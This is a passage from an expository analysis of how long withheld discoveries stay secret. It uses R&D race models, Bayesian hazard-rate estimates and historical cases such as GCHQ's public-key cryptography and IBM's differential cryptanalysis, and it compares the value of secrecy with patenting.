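The field evidence that Doraszelski reviews tends to show lagging firms trying to catch up. Khanna found in 1995 that makers of high-end computers who had fallen behind the technological frontier tried to close the gap, and Lerner found in 1997 that disk-drive firms trailing the industry leader were more likely to innovate. These firms could see that they were behind, so the results are a poor guide to how rivals will behave when a discovery is kept secret, unless those rivals hear that somebody has succeeded.

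### Learning that a result is possible

Rivals may stop searching because they doubt that there is anything to find. Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, modeled firms that do not know their own hazard rate. As time passes without success, they become more pessimistic, cut their spending and may leave the race. News that someone has succeeded can reverse this, even if the method stays secret. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, found that when a rival completes an intermediate stage, a firm's chance of winning falls, but the firm also learns that the project may be easier than it feared.

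To put numbers on this, suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a result is possible. If it is, a search costing $10 million a year would find it at a rate of 0.8 a year, and the result would be worth $50 million. The search pays as long as the rival's belief that the result is possible, multiplied by 0.8 × $50 million, exceeds $10 million. It therefore pays while the belief is above 25%. By Bayes' rule, the belief after t years without success is

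exp(−0.8t)/(exp(−0.8t) + 1),

which falls to 25% after about sixteen months. The rival then gives up. If the result is in fact possible, there is a two-thirds chance that the rival has found it by then, and in the remaining third of cases it never will. But if the finder lets slip after the rival has quit that the thing can be done, the rival's belief goes to 100% and the search resumes at 0.8 a year. It then succeeds in fifteen months on average.

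The news changes only what the rival does. The finder already knew the result was possible, so it should have used a rate of 0.8 for as long as the rival kept searching. Averaging in the rival's doubts would have given a starting rate of 0.4, which is too low. A hint about the kind of result could raise the rate further by showing the rival which approaches to drop.

News of success may take time to have an effect. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) model research in which an investment produces its success or failure only after a fixed lag, so the hazard today depends on what searchers invested one lag earlier. If an experiment takes six months, a new experiment prompted by a rumour cannot succeed for at least six months. Rivals can also learn from each other's behaviour without any rumour. In Moscarini and Squintani (2010), *Competitive experimentation with private information*, each of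 two firms has private information about the hazard rate and sees only whether the other has left the race. A laboratory that visibly keeps a team on an unfashionable problem may reveal some of what it knows.

The race to sequence the human genome is a well-documented case of rivals speeding up. As Doraszelski recounts, the company Celera Genomics challenged the public Human Genome Project in 1998. The project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and greatly increased its pace during 1999. Celera, which began as the underdog, completed a draft in 2000. If the work remaining in 1998 was fixed, the public project had to work 40% faster to finish in five years instead of seven.

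The Human Genome Project had a target date before Celera appeared, so its leaders already expected to succeed. They learned from Celera's entry that they had a competitor with a faster timetable. The case is good evidence that rivals can increase their effort when they see a reason to, but weak evidence about the effect of learning that a result is possible.

Doraszelski's other example is closer in that respect. In 2000 the chip maker Transmeta unveiled a processor that ran Intel-compatible software on much less power, and Intel promised to match its power consumption in the first half of 2001. But Intel learned what was possible while also facing competition and having a product it could study. Neither case allows an estimate of how much the news alone would raise a rival's hazard rate.

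### A follower catching up with a halted leader

Gan's model combines growing computing power with knowledge that spreads from a leader. One country leads in AI and another follows six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through *diffusion*, the spread of the leader's methods:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (gap in capability).

If the leader halts, diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. Own research has to do most of the work at the end. When own research runs at a constant speed a and the gap starts at G, the follower draws level after

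ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months.

In his full calibration, the follower takes 12 months to catch up with a halted leader, twice its original lag. At the start, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress.

Gan then considers a case in which both countries pause, their computing power keeps growing, and the follower later resumes in secret while the leader stays paused. The gap in capability is the same as before, but the follower can now do more research of its own. It catches up in 8.6 months if it resumes after one year and in 5.7 months if it resumes after two. The simple formula gives nearly the same answers. Research capacity doubles each year in his calibration, so after two years a is four times as large, and a 12-month wait falls to 5.1 months.

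Secrecy lowers the diffusion term, which delays rivals less as the other term grows. In the simple formula, halving δ adds more than four months to the catch-up time at the start but less than one month after two years of growth in computing power. In Gan's full model, halving δ at the start adds about three months. These figures are for a country's whole AI capability. A single withheld insight would be a small part of what diffuses, so keeping it secret would presumably add less time.

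Gan took the starting figure of 12 months and the six-month lag from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the follower's own research speed and δ to match. He assumed that computing power doubles every six months and that research capacity grows with its square root. The 81% share for diffusion follows from these choices and is not a measurement. The fall to 5.7 months also depends on them, especially on the assumed growth of computing power.

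His follower is also deterministic. AI catastrophes and the detection of cheating are random in his model, but the follower's capability follows an equation and reaches the leader's on a definite date. That may be reasonable for a national research programme, which adds up thousands of small advances, just as a search with many stages finishes close to its average time. It is much less reasonable for one insight. If a rival takes 12 months on average to find a particular result, the chance that it does so within six months is 39% with a constant hazard, 26% with two equal stages and zero in a deterministic model.

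## Estimating an unknown rate from the first discovery and from past secrets

So far we have treated the hazard rate as a given number, such as 0.1 a year for each searcher, but a finder rarely knows it. The finder can count the laboratories in its field and guess their budgets, but it has seen the discovery happen only once, and a quick success can come from an easy problem or from luck. For example, somebody succeeds within two years 63% of the time if the field's total rate is 0.5 a year, and still 18% of the time if the total rate is only 0.1 a year.

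Two kinds of evidence can narrow the range: how long the field took to make the discovery and how long comparable secrets have lasted.

### Learning from a single success

Suppose every searcher has the same unknown rate λ, which depends on how hard the problem is. Before the discovery, the finder describes its uncertainty with a *gamma distribution*, in which the probability of a given λ is proportional to

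λ^(a−1) × exp(−bλ).

The distribution has shape parameter a and rate parameter b, so the mean of λ is a/b. Holding this prior (the finder's belief before the new evidence) is roughly equivalent to having seen a successes in b searcher-years, where a searcher-year is one searcher working for one year. Moscarini and Squintani use the same distribution in an example of their research race, for the part of the hazard that both firms share.

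With a = 1 and b = 10, the average rate is 0.1 a year. There is a 10% chance that the true rate is below 0.011 and a 10% chance that it is above 0.23, so the top of the finder's 80% range is more than twenty times the bottom.

Now suppose N searchers worked for T years until one succeeded. The probability of that record is proportional to λ × exp(−NTλ), with one factor of λ for the success and the exponential for NT searcher-years in which nothing else happened. Bayes' rule says to multiply this by the prior, which gives

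λ^a × exp(−(b+NT)λ).

This is another gamma distribution, with shape a + 1 and rate parameter b + NT. If M rivals remain and λ were known, the secret would survive to time t with probability exp(−Mλt). Averaging that over the updated distribution gives

S(t) = ((b + NT)/(b + NT + Mt))^(a+1).

The earlier field of five searchers made its discovery after two years, with a = 1 and b = 10. Four rivals remain and b + NT = 20, so S(t) = (20/(20 + 4t))². The median wait for rediscovery is 2.1 years, the mean is 5 years, and nine in ten secrets are rediscovered within 10.8 years.

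The updated average rate is 2/20, or 0.1 a year, the same as before, because the finder expected one success in ten searcher-years under the prior. If four rivals each had a rate of exactly 0.1, their combined rate would be 0.4 a year, and the wait would have a median of 1.7 years, a mean of 2.5 and a 90th percentile of 5.8. The table compares the two cases.

| Time since the first discovery | Chance still secret, rate unknown | Chance still secret, rate known to be 0.4 |
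|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 91% | 90% |
| 1 year | 69% | 67% |
| 5 years | 25% | 14% |
| 10 years | 11% | 2% |
| 20 years | 4% | 0.03% |

Not knowing the rate makes almost no difference for the first year. After that, it produces a *long tail*, meaning that very long waits are much more common than under an exponential curve. These waits occur when the problem turns out to be hard and the finder was lucky.

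The mean wait doubles because averaging the possible waits gives a longer time than averaging the possible rates and converting the result to a wait. Suppose the combined rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1 a year. The average rate is 0.55, which corresponds to a wait of 1.8 years. But the two possible mean waits are ten years and one year, which average 5.5 years.

In the worked case, the longest-lived tenth of secrets accounts for more than half of the mean. A finder who plans around the five-year mean is therefore relying mostly on an outcome that has a one-in-ten chance. With an adoption lag of three months, the expected delay gained is 4.8 years, but the median is 1.8 years. The long tail hardly matters to a finder who needs six months to repair something, because the chance of getting six months is 83% with the rate unknown and 82% with it known.

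### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

A field that took longer to make the discovery will probably take longer to repeat it. The next table keeps the same prior, five searchers and four remaining rivals.

| Time the field took | Median further wait | Mean further wait | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.3 years | 3.1 years | 6.8 years |
| 2 years | 2.1 years | 5.0 years | 10.8 years |
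| 10 years | 6.2 years | 15 years | 32 years |

A twentyfold difference in the time to the first discovery changes the median by a factor of less than five, because a single success is weak evidence and the estimate still depends heavily on the prior. After a two-year search, the median would be 1.1 years if the finder had started from an average rate of 1 a year (b = 1), and 11.4 years if the finder had started from 0.01 a year (b = 100). Two finders with the same record can therefore correctly calculate medians that differ tenfold because their priors differ.

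The count of searcher-years should include teams that tried and gave up, which an outsider can easily miss. It should start when the discovery first became possible, which may be long after people began to want it. Teams that duplicate each other's work provide less evidence than the same number of teams working independently.

The estimate also depends on the assumption that all searchers share one rate. If each searcher instead has its own rate, drawn independently from the same prior, the finder's success is no evidence about its rivals' rates, and their two years of failure slightly lower the estimates of those rates. The survival probability becomes (12/(12 + t))⁴, with a median of 2.3 years and a mean of 4. The mean is shorter than with a shared rate because four independent draws are unlikely to all be low. In Moscarini and Squintani's example, each firm's hazard is the sum of a known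 part that reflects its own efficiency and an unknown part common to both firms. That is probably closer to real research, where some problems are hard for everyone and some laboratories are better than others.

### Why the rate appears to fall

The longer a secret stays intact, the more the finder should lower its estimate of the rate. In the worked case, the expected combined rate after t quiet years is 2/(5 + t), which falls from 0.4 a year at the start to 0.2 after five years and 0.1 after fifteen. The expected remaining wait grows from five years to ten and then to twenty. These estimates change even if the rivals have not slowed down, because the quiet years are evidence that the problem is harder than the finder thought.

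The same thing happens when someone pools data on many secrets. Suppose 50 secrets have a constant hazard of 2 a year and another 50 have a constant hazard of 0.1 a year. About 48% of the secrets end in the first year, 20% of those left end in the second, and 11% of those still left end in the third. The rate falls because the easy secrets tend to end first, so nearly all that remain by the third year are hard.

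Proschan (2000), in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, a reprint of a 1963 paper, studied air-conditioning failures in a fleet of jets. The pooled data seemed to show a failure rate that fell over time. But each aircraft had a constant rate, and the pooled rate fell because those rates differed between aircraft, not because the air conditioners became more reliable with age. In the same way, a falling rate in a collection of secrets does not show that any individual secret becomes safer with age.

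Improving tools have the opposite effect. If every rival's rate also doubled each year, the 90th percentile in the worked case would fall from 10.8 years to 3.1.

### Races in which firms learn how hard the problem is

Rivals learn too, and when they grow pessimistic and cut back their research, the true rate of discovery falls along with the estimate. In Malueg and Tsutsui's model of such a race, having more firms tends to make each one work harder for any given belief about the problem. But more firms also produce more failures, which changes how fast they all grow pessimistic, so a crowded race may have more research per firm at some dates and less at others.

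Hussain, in *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, solved a version of this race exactly. In it, the innovation is either impossible or possible with a known difficulty. Each firm's research effort equals the effort it would make if it were certain the innovation was possible, multiplied by the probability it currently assigns to that. Suppose firms initially put this probability at 50%, and each would have a hazard of 0.4 a year if the innovation were possible. If they held their effort steady for a year without success, the probability would fall to 31% with two firms and to 12% with five. Extra rivals therefore increase research at the start of Hussain's race and reduce it later.

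His example is cold fusion, the supposed production of nuclear energy at room temperature. After two University of Utah scientists announced it in 1989, many laboratories tried to reproduce the experiment. Most failed, and research declined to a low but steady level. Someone who made a real discovery in such a field would face few rivals, so a constant hazard rate fitted to the busy early period would be much too high.

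Firms may also leave together. In Moscarini and Squintani's model, each firm treats its rival's persistence as a sign that the rival has favourable private information. When one quits, the other learns that its rival's information was worse than it had assumed, and may quit at once, wishing it had left earlier. Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse. They mention the "fifth generation" computer projects of the 1980s, which teams in Japan, the United States, Britain and continental Europe all abandoned around the start of the 1990s. The machines had failed commercially, which may explain the exits without any private information. Still, the total hazard facing a secret may fall in steps as groups of searchers leave, and a finder who sees one well-informed rival give up should consider whether others will follow.

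News of a success raises a rival's estimate of its own rate. In the gamma example, a rival with the same prior might know that five teams have worked for two years but not that one of them succeeded. It would count no successes in ten searcher-years and estimate its own rate at 1/20, or 0.05 a year. Hearing about the discovery would double that estimate to 2/20, or 0.1 a year, even if the news revealed nothing about the method.

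In Choi's model, this effect can lead a follower to speed up when its rival finishes a stage, instead of dropping out as it might in the model by Fudenberg and colleagues. Choi suggests this could help explain why firms sometimes shelve an innovation, presumably because using it would show competitors that the problem is easier than they feared. These results are theoretical and don't include a measured rate. Measuring one requires secrets whose rediscovery dates are known.

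### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, kept one of the best-documented secrets of this kind: public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls that in the 1960s everyone, himself included, thought this was obviously impossible, so nobody had a reason to look for it. He changed his mind after finding a 1944 Bell Telephone report on a system in which the person receiving a call adds noise to the line and then subtracts it. An eavesdropper hears only the mixture, and the caller and receiver need no shared secret. One night Ellis asked himself whether ordinary encryption could work similarly, and within minutes he had proved that it could in principle. He wrote it up in January 1970.

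Ellis had no practical method, and GCHQ took almost four years to find one. Cocks proposed a scheme in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (20 November 1973) that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. It is essentially the algorithm that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman later published as RSA. Malcolm Williamson proposed a different scheme in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* in January 1974. He later found a simpler way for two people to create a shared key, but did not write it up until August 1976.

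Outside the agency, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman presented the idea of public-key cryptography at a conference in June 1976, and that November they published the same simpler method Williamson had found. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman's report on RSA is dated 4 April 1977.

| Withheld discovery | Found at GCHQ | Published by others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
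| Encryption based on factoring | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| The simpler key exchange | Between January 1974 and August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months to 2 years 10 months |

The last gap is vague because Ellis says only that Williamson wrote up the method long after he thought of it. The date of the 1974 paper would be the wrong one to use because that paper describes another scheme.

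These three observations are also not independent. Cocks's method went undiscovered by others for 3 years 4 months, and two and a half of those years passed before Diffie and Hellman presented the general idea. Outsiders then took only ten months to find a working method, less than a quarter of the time GCHQ had needed to get from the idea to the method. Most of the 3 years 4 months probably passed because outsiders didn't yet have the idea, which they needed to find the method. A finder who withholds both a concept and a method that depends on it should expect others to find the method soon after they find the concept.

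In 1977 Ralph Merkle and Hellman published a public-key scheme based on a different mathematical puzzle, the knapsack problem. Ellis says that nobody in the closed community had anticipated it, so the outside researchers were not simply repeating GCHQ's discoveries a few years later.

### Differential cryptanalysis at IBM

IBM's secret lasted much longer. Around 1974, the company designed the cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. The designers already knew about *differential cryptanalysis*, an attack in which a codebreaker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference changes as it passes through the cipher. Some patterns of change are more likely than others, and they reveal information about the key.

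Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explains that the team chose parts of DES specifically to resist the attack. IBM published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design. After discussions with the US National Security Agency (NSA), IBM decided that publishing the reasons would reveal the technique, which works against many ciphers and gave the United States an advantage over other countries.

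DES suggests that a product can contain the results of a secret for years without revealing the secret. Biham and Shamir described differential cryptanalysis in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, a report dated 19 July 1990, about sixteen years after IBM knew of the attack. By then codebreakers had been able to study DES for more than a decade. According to Coppersmith, some outside researchers worked out several of IBM's design rules by reverse engineering.

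The date of rediscovery is less clear than the date of the report. Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to break another cipher in 1988, the year Biham and Shamir began their work. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 but kept the technique to himself. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, shortly before Biham and Shamir's papers. The gap is therefore fourteen years to the first partial rediscovery and sixteen years to the full account.

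Fourteen years passed without a rediscovery, and then several researchers made one within about two years. If the rate were constant at one rediscovery per fourteen years, the chance of another in the two years after the first would be only 13%. The later researchers may have influenced each other, because Shamir's demonstration showed that a strong attack existed. But the cluster is also consistent with a rate that had risen by the late 1980s as academic interest in cryptography grew. In that case, an average over the sixteen years would be too high for 1975 and too low for 1988.

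### Secrets missing from the record

These cases give only a rough estimate of the rediscovery rate. Leaving out the simpler key exchange because its date is uncertain, the gaps are 6.4, 3.4 and about 16 years. That makes three rediscoveries in 25.8 years of secrecy, or 0.12 a year, and a mean wait of 8.6 years. Even if the three cases were independent and fairly chosen, an estimate that starts from very little prior information would give an 80% chance that the true mean lies between about 5 and 23 years.

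The past secrets we know about are not a fair sample. GCHQ did not disclose its work on public key cryptography until 1997, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. It released two of Ellis's papers from 1970 only in 2016, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*. Ellis explains that agencies normally reveal such secrets only when it is clear that "no further benefit can be obtained from continued secrecy". Rediscovery by outsiders is one of the main ways to lose that benefit. A result that nobody outside has found is still valuable, so it stays classified and out of the sample.

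Statisticians call an observation *censored* when they know only that the event had not happened by a certain date. Under a constant hazard, the estimated rate is the number of rediscoveries divided by the total years of secrecy, including the years of secrets that are still intact and therefore censored. Suppose three more secrets, comparable to the ones above, have each lasted twenty years so far. The estimate becomes three rediscoveries in 85.8 years, and the estimated mean wait rises from 8.6 years to 29.

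That correction works only for someone who knows the unfinished secrets exist. Outsiders do not, so they face *selection bias*, meaning that the cases they can see differ systematically from the rest. If the true mean wait were twenty years and only secrets that ended within twenty years came to light, the visible ones would have lasted 8.4 years on average. The three cases here have almost exactly that average, so they cannot show whether the typical wait is nearer nine years or twenty.

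Other biases make secrets look safer than they are. Historians have little reason to record a case where a laboratory withheld a result for three weeks before somebody else published it. IBM's sixteen years of secrecy are remembered partly because they are unusual. The gaps also end at the first publication, although a foreign intelligence service could have found differential cryptanalysis in 1980 and kept it secret too. The NSA would have most wanted to know the date of such a discovery, since it was concerned with other countries. Finally, the gaps come from a period when few people outside governments were looking. Ellis, writing about a decade after Diffie and Hellman's paper, places most of the academic work in the years since it appeared.

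These errors bias the estimate in different directions, and nobody knows their sizes. The cases show that important mathematical ideas can stay secret for three to sixteen years while capable people work on related problems. A better estimate needs a sample that includes the secrets nobody rediscovered, and software vulnerability data come closer to providing one.

### How often two teams make the same discovery

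Open science has much larger samples, though of a different event. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and normally submit each finished structure to the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it confidential until publication. When two teams solve the same protein, even the team that loses the race leaves a dated record. Hill and Stein (2020), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these records to identify such races. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports more than 1,600 of them between 1999 and 2017.

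Clancy, in his research review *How common is independent discovery*, reports that the share of proteins involved was 2.9%. He notes that the second team may have been working on a closely related protein rather than an identical one. Nearly every structure goes into the data bank, so it provides close to a full count of the field's finished work and is far better evidence than a list of famous coincidences.

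The 2.9% is still not a hazard rate for secrets, because it is a share of discoveries and has no unit of time. A second team appears in the count only if it was far enough along to finish independently. Once a structure is public, other teams have little reason to solve it again, so publication censors almost every rediscovery that would have come later. The rate therefore depends on how long the second team had before publication. If it had one year, 2.9% corresponds to a hazard of about 0.03 a year and a mean wait of 34 years. If it had two months, the hazard is 0.18 a year and the mean wait is under six years.

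Clancy does a similar calculation. He assumes a 2–3% chance of independent discovery during a one-year project and supposes that the first researcher drops the idea. If the chance stayed the same every year, there would be a 54–67% probability that nobody published the idea in the next twenty years. If the same 2–3% chance applied to a two-year project, the probability would be 74–82%. He acknowledges that the chance may change as knowledge accumulates and that ideas differ greatly in importance.

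The second weakness is particularly serious for withheld discoveries, which are likely to have more searchers than the average protein. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) found many simultaneous discoveries among Nobel Prize-winning papers, and Clancy also concludes that they are fairly common for ideas that people expect to be big. On the other hand, an unsolved protein structure is an obvious target, while some secrets, like Ellis's, answer a question that nobody else has thought to ask. For those secrets, 2.9% could be too high.

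Other counts depend heavily on what the researchers treat as the same discovery. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics that Clancy describes, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. Assuming they were halfway through on average, he puts the risk at about 2.5% per project, close to the figure for proteins. For US patents, he compares 1,329 formal disputes over who invented something first with 6.3 million successful applications and gets 0.02%. Thompson and Kuhn's method, which relied on blocked applications, gave 10–11%, also for US patents, which is about 500 times as high. Formal disputes miss most cases, and blocked applications may include inventions that only partly overlap.

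Clancy also estimates that, within a decade, at most about 8% of patented inventions block a later application that is then abandoned. As a measure of reinvention, this would mean a hazard of 0.008 a year. But most inventors who might have repeated the work could look up the patent and stop, so the figure is weak evidence of what they would have done if the first inventor had kept the invention secret.

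Wars and closed borders remove that difficulty, because they cut off communication while both sides continue their research. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose work Clancy reviews, studied science during the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. The share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%, and the titles of the two sides' papers became less alike each year until the war ended. The two sides should have kept producing similar work if any competent researcher would have made the same discoveries next.

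During the Cold War the separation lasted for decades. Borjas and Doran, also in Clancy's review, describe areas of mathematics that Soviet researchers developed extensively and Americans hardly touched. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact resumed, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. This story survives because it is striking, so it can't show how often such cases occur. It does show that the long tail in the gamma calculation corresponds to something real, because a capable searcher who badly wanted the answer spent twenty years without finding what others already knew.

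## How secrecy changes what rivals do

In the patent race models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde, everyone sees the first success and stops searching. If the first discoverer hides the success, the prize still appears unclaimed, so rivals keep searching until one of them eventually makes the same discovery and ends the secrecy.

In the earlier case, four remaining rivals each have a hazard rate of 0.1 a year, so one of them repeats the discovery after 2.5 years on average. If each spends $10 million a year, together they can expect to spend $100 million on a result that somebody already has. Eight rivals would spend twice as much a year for half as long, so the expected total would still be $100 million. That total equals one rival's yearly spending divided by its hazard rate, however many rivals there are.

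According to Denicolò and Franzoni (2008), in *Innovation, Duplication, and the Contract Theory of Patents*, the threat of duplication may push the finder of a withheld discovery to license it early, but the available evidence suggests that firms seldom do so.

### Whether publication reduces duplicated work

Many models of patent races assume that disclosure prevents duplication. *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* (Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues, 2020) tests this assumption using a change in US law. The US patent office by default publishes applications filed from 29 November 2000 onwards 18 months after filing. It published earlier applications only when it granted the patent.

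To measure duplication, Lück and colleagues counted how often examiners cited a patent when objecting that the invention in someone else's later application was not new or was obvious. Their main comparison covered about 17,400 patents filed only in the United States, in the months just before and after the change. These objections fell by 10–13% in US data and by 5–10% in European data.

Lück and colleagues also compared US and European applications for the same invention and found a fall of about 7%. They then compared US-only patents with inventions that also had foreign applications, which foreign offices would have published anyway, and found an additional fall of 3–4.5% for the US-only patents. When they matched patents whose inventors had opted out of early publication to similar older ones, they found no significant change, as one would expect if publication caused the fall.

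This is good evidence that disclosure reduces overlap, but it probably understates the effect of ending a lasting secret. The reform only made publication earlier, so it could not help anyone who duplicated an invention within the first 18 months. The study also measures overlapping patent claims rather than wasted research. Lück and colleagues saw no drop in research spending or patents, so firms may have moved their money to other projects, or their lawyers may have written claims that avoided the published ones.

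### What a secret is worth to its finder

A finder who cares only about profit will compare the secret with a patent. Let the result earn π a year for as long as nobody else has it. With discounting and the risk of rediscovery, the secret is worth

π × ∫ exp(−(r+λ)t) dt = π/(r+λ).

A patent that lasts T years gives a certain income until it expires and, in the simplest case, nothing afterwards. It is worth

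π(1 − exp(−rT))/r.

A patent and a secret are worth the same when λ = r/(exp(rT) − 1). At a discount rate r of 5% and a patent length T of 20 years, a secret is worth more than a patent only if the hazard rate λ is below about 2.9% a year, which means an average wait of more than 34 years before someone else makes the discovery. For a result that earns $1 million a year, the patent is worth $12.6 million, while a secret with a hazard rate of 10% a year is worth $6.7 million.

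This threshold is hard to meet, since the rough estimate from the codebreaking cases, 0.12 a year, is four times as high. But the threshold depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Secrecy pays if λ is below | Average wait at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate 5%, 20-year patent | 2.9% a year | 34 years |
| Discount rate 10% | 1.6% a year | 64 years |
| Patent holds up only half the time | 10.8% a year | 9 years |
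| Finder and one rival share the market after rediscovery | 9.8% a year | 10 years |

A higher discount rate favours the patent, because the secret's advantage is the income it may still bring after year 20. In the third row, a patent that fails is worth nothing. *Patenting in the Shadow of Independent Discoveries by Rivals* (Zhang, 2011) cites a count of 300 final court rulings on validity, of which 138 went against the patent. Somebody had thought those patents worth fighting over, so the failure rate for ordinary ones may be quite different. In the last row, the rival also keeps the discovery secret, and each firm then earns 44% of the original profit, as in a standard model of two competing producers.

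Firms seem to respond to how well they can keep a secret. Outsiders can usually examine a product more easily than the process that made it. Ganglmair and Reimers (2019), in *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation*, found that when US states strengthened trade-secret laws, patents on processes fell relative to patents on products.

### When a rival can patent the secret

Surveys often find that firms consider secrecy better protection than patents. Kultti, Takalo and Toikka (2007) argue in *Secrecy versus patenting* that firms still patent because a competitor may patent the same invention if they keep it secret. A firm then has to choose between patenting and letting the competitor patent.

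A firm will accept a weaker patent when rediscovery is more likely. In a simple example, two firms work on the same innovation, and each decides how to protect it before learning whether the other has succeeded. If both succeed and both apply, each has an even chance of getting the patent. Suppose a secret holds 90% of the time and two firms sharing the market would each earn 44% of a monopolist's profit. If each firm has a 50% chance of success, patenting is better whatever the other firm does, as long as the patent holds more than 65% of the time. If the chance of success is only 10%, the patent must hold more than 85% of the time.

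In Zhang's model, firms find the innovation one after another, and everyone knows who has it. Early finders tend to keep it secret, and a later one patents it, which makes it public. An early finder has more to lose by publishing because it shares the market with few others, while a late finder already has several competitors. In Zhang's example with three firms, a patent that works 30% of the time is worthwhile for the second finder but not for the first, even though both face the same law and market.

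The first finder may then lose the right to use its own discovery. Zhang mentions two laboratories, New England Biolabs and Bethesda Research Labs, that made and sold a modified enzyme without applying for a patent. Harvard researchers later received a patent and threatened to sue them. Some legal systems have a *prior-use defence*, which lets a firm keep using what it had already found for itself. Denicolò and Franzoni (2004) argue against this protection in *Patents, Secrets, and the First-Inventor Defense*. They conclude that a second inventor should be able to exclude a first inventor who relied on secrecy, if the law sets the length of patents well.

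### Hidden breakthroughs and the timing of disclosure

A finder can also keep a result secret and publish it later. *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2016) models a race in which each firm has a breakthrough at a constant rate λ, unseen by the other firms. The firm then improves its innovation in secret, quickly at first and then more slowly. It chooses when to patent, and the patent ends the race for every firm.

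Let W(T) be what a firm gets by patenting at time T after its breakthrough, and L(T) what each loser gets. With N rivals, research costs of c a year and a discount rate of r, the firm should patent when

W′(T) = c + rW(T) + Nλ × [W(T) − L(T)].

The left side is the gain from improving the innovation for a little longer. The right side is the loss from doing so: more research spending, a later reward, and the risk that a rival patents first. Each rival waits the same time T after its own breakthrough before patenting, so rivals patent at the combined rate at which they made breakthroughs T years earlier, which is Nλ.

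Suppose the winner earns 100 × (1 − exp(−T)) million dollars and the losers earn nothing. Each firm spends $1 million a year, the discount rate is 5%, and each firm's breakthrough rate is 0.1 a year. With one rival, a firm hides its breakthrough for two years. With four rivals, it hides it for 14 months, and for nine months if every firm's breakthrough rate doubles.

When one of these five firms patents after 14 months, there is a 37% chance that at least one of the others already has the breakthrough. The date of the next publication may therefore be a poor guide to when someone else first made a withheld discovery.

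Stronger patent rights can delay or hasten disclosure. They delay it if they raise the gain from further improvement by more than they raise the cost of waiting. In the worked case with four rivals, a stronger right that doubled every reward would delay patenting by four days. One that added $20 million to the reward for even the roughest version would bring patenting forward by two months, because firms would have more to lose by being second.

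Hopenhayn and Squintani fitted a longer version of their model to the US seed industry of the late 1980s. They found that firms patented too soon, and that the best research time for society would have been 43% longer. They could not observe how fast a new seed's value grew, so they chose growth rates that matched the industry's research times and returns. The 43% therefore illustrates how strong the fear of being beaten could be, but does not measure it directly.

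### Concealing a technology on the way to a product

*Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models two firms racing to develop a product. Each can work with an old technology or first look for a new one that would make development faster. Neither firm sees how the other divides its effort or whether it has found the new technology. A firm that finds it can either patent it and offer the rival a licence, or keep it secret.

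Suppose the product takes four years on average with the old technology. Finding the new technology takes 20 months on average, and completing the product with it takes another year. The new route is faster, so both firms begin by looking for the new technology, and firm A finds it first.

If firm A patents its discovery, firm B learns that it is behind. Without a licence, B's best response is to stop looking and develop the product with the old technology, which gives it a 20% chance of winning. If A conceals its discovery, B doesn't know to change its plans and keeps looking for something A already has, so its chance of winning is only 18.75%.

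Licensing has an advantage too, because two firms using the new technology finish sooner and spend less on research. Kim and Poggi let A set the licence fee, so A can keep everything except what B could have expected without a licence. With research costs of $1 million a year for each firm, A's expected payoff is

- with a patent and a licence, 80% of the prize minus $0.2 million
- with concealment, 81.25% of the prize minus $0.81 million.

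Concealment is therefore better once the prize exceeds $49 million. Below that, the saving in research costs is worth more than the extra 1.25 percentage points.

This calculation assumes that a prior-use defence always succeeds, so A could not use its patent against a rival who had also found the technology. A weaker defence makes patenting more attractive, because A might then shut out such a rival or charge it a fee. In this example, if the defence succeeds less than 89% of the time, the firms can sustain patenting and licensing however large the prize. Kim and Poggi find more generally that firms conceal when the prize and the protection for prior users are both large enough. Between the conditions that sustain patenting and those that lead to concealment, firms may disclose some of the time.

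In the worked case, the product arrives after 16 months on average if the firms share the technology and after nearly 20 if they conceal it. A firm gains only slightly from concealment, however, so a factor the model omits, such as the risk of leaks, could easily reverse the choice. Kim and Poggi have not tested their predictions on data, but they suggest comparing industries where prior use is easy to prove with industries where it is hard.

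### When firms stop disclosing

A firm may also conceal a success because it expects its rival to give up soon. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms working on a problem that may be impossible. A firm that solves it can disclose the solution for a reward, which lets its rival work on the final product too, or say nothing and work on the product alone. Firms can quit at any time, but they cannot return, and nobody sees them leave.

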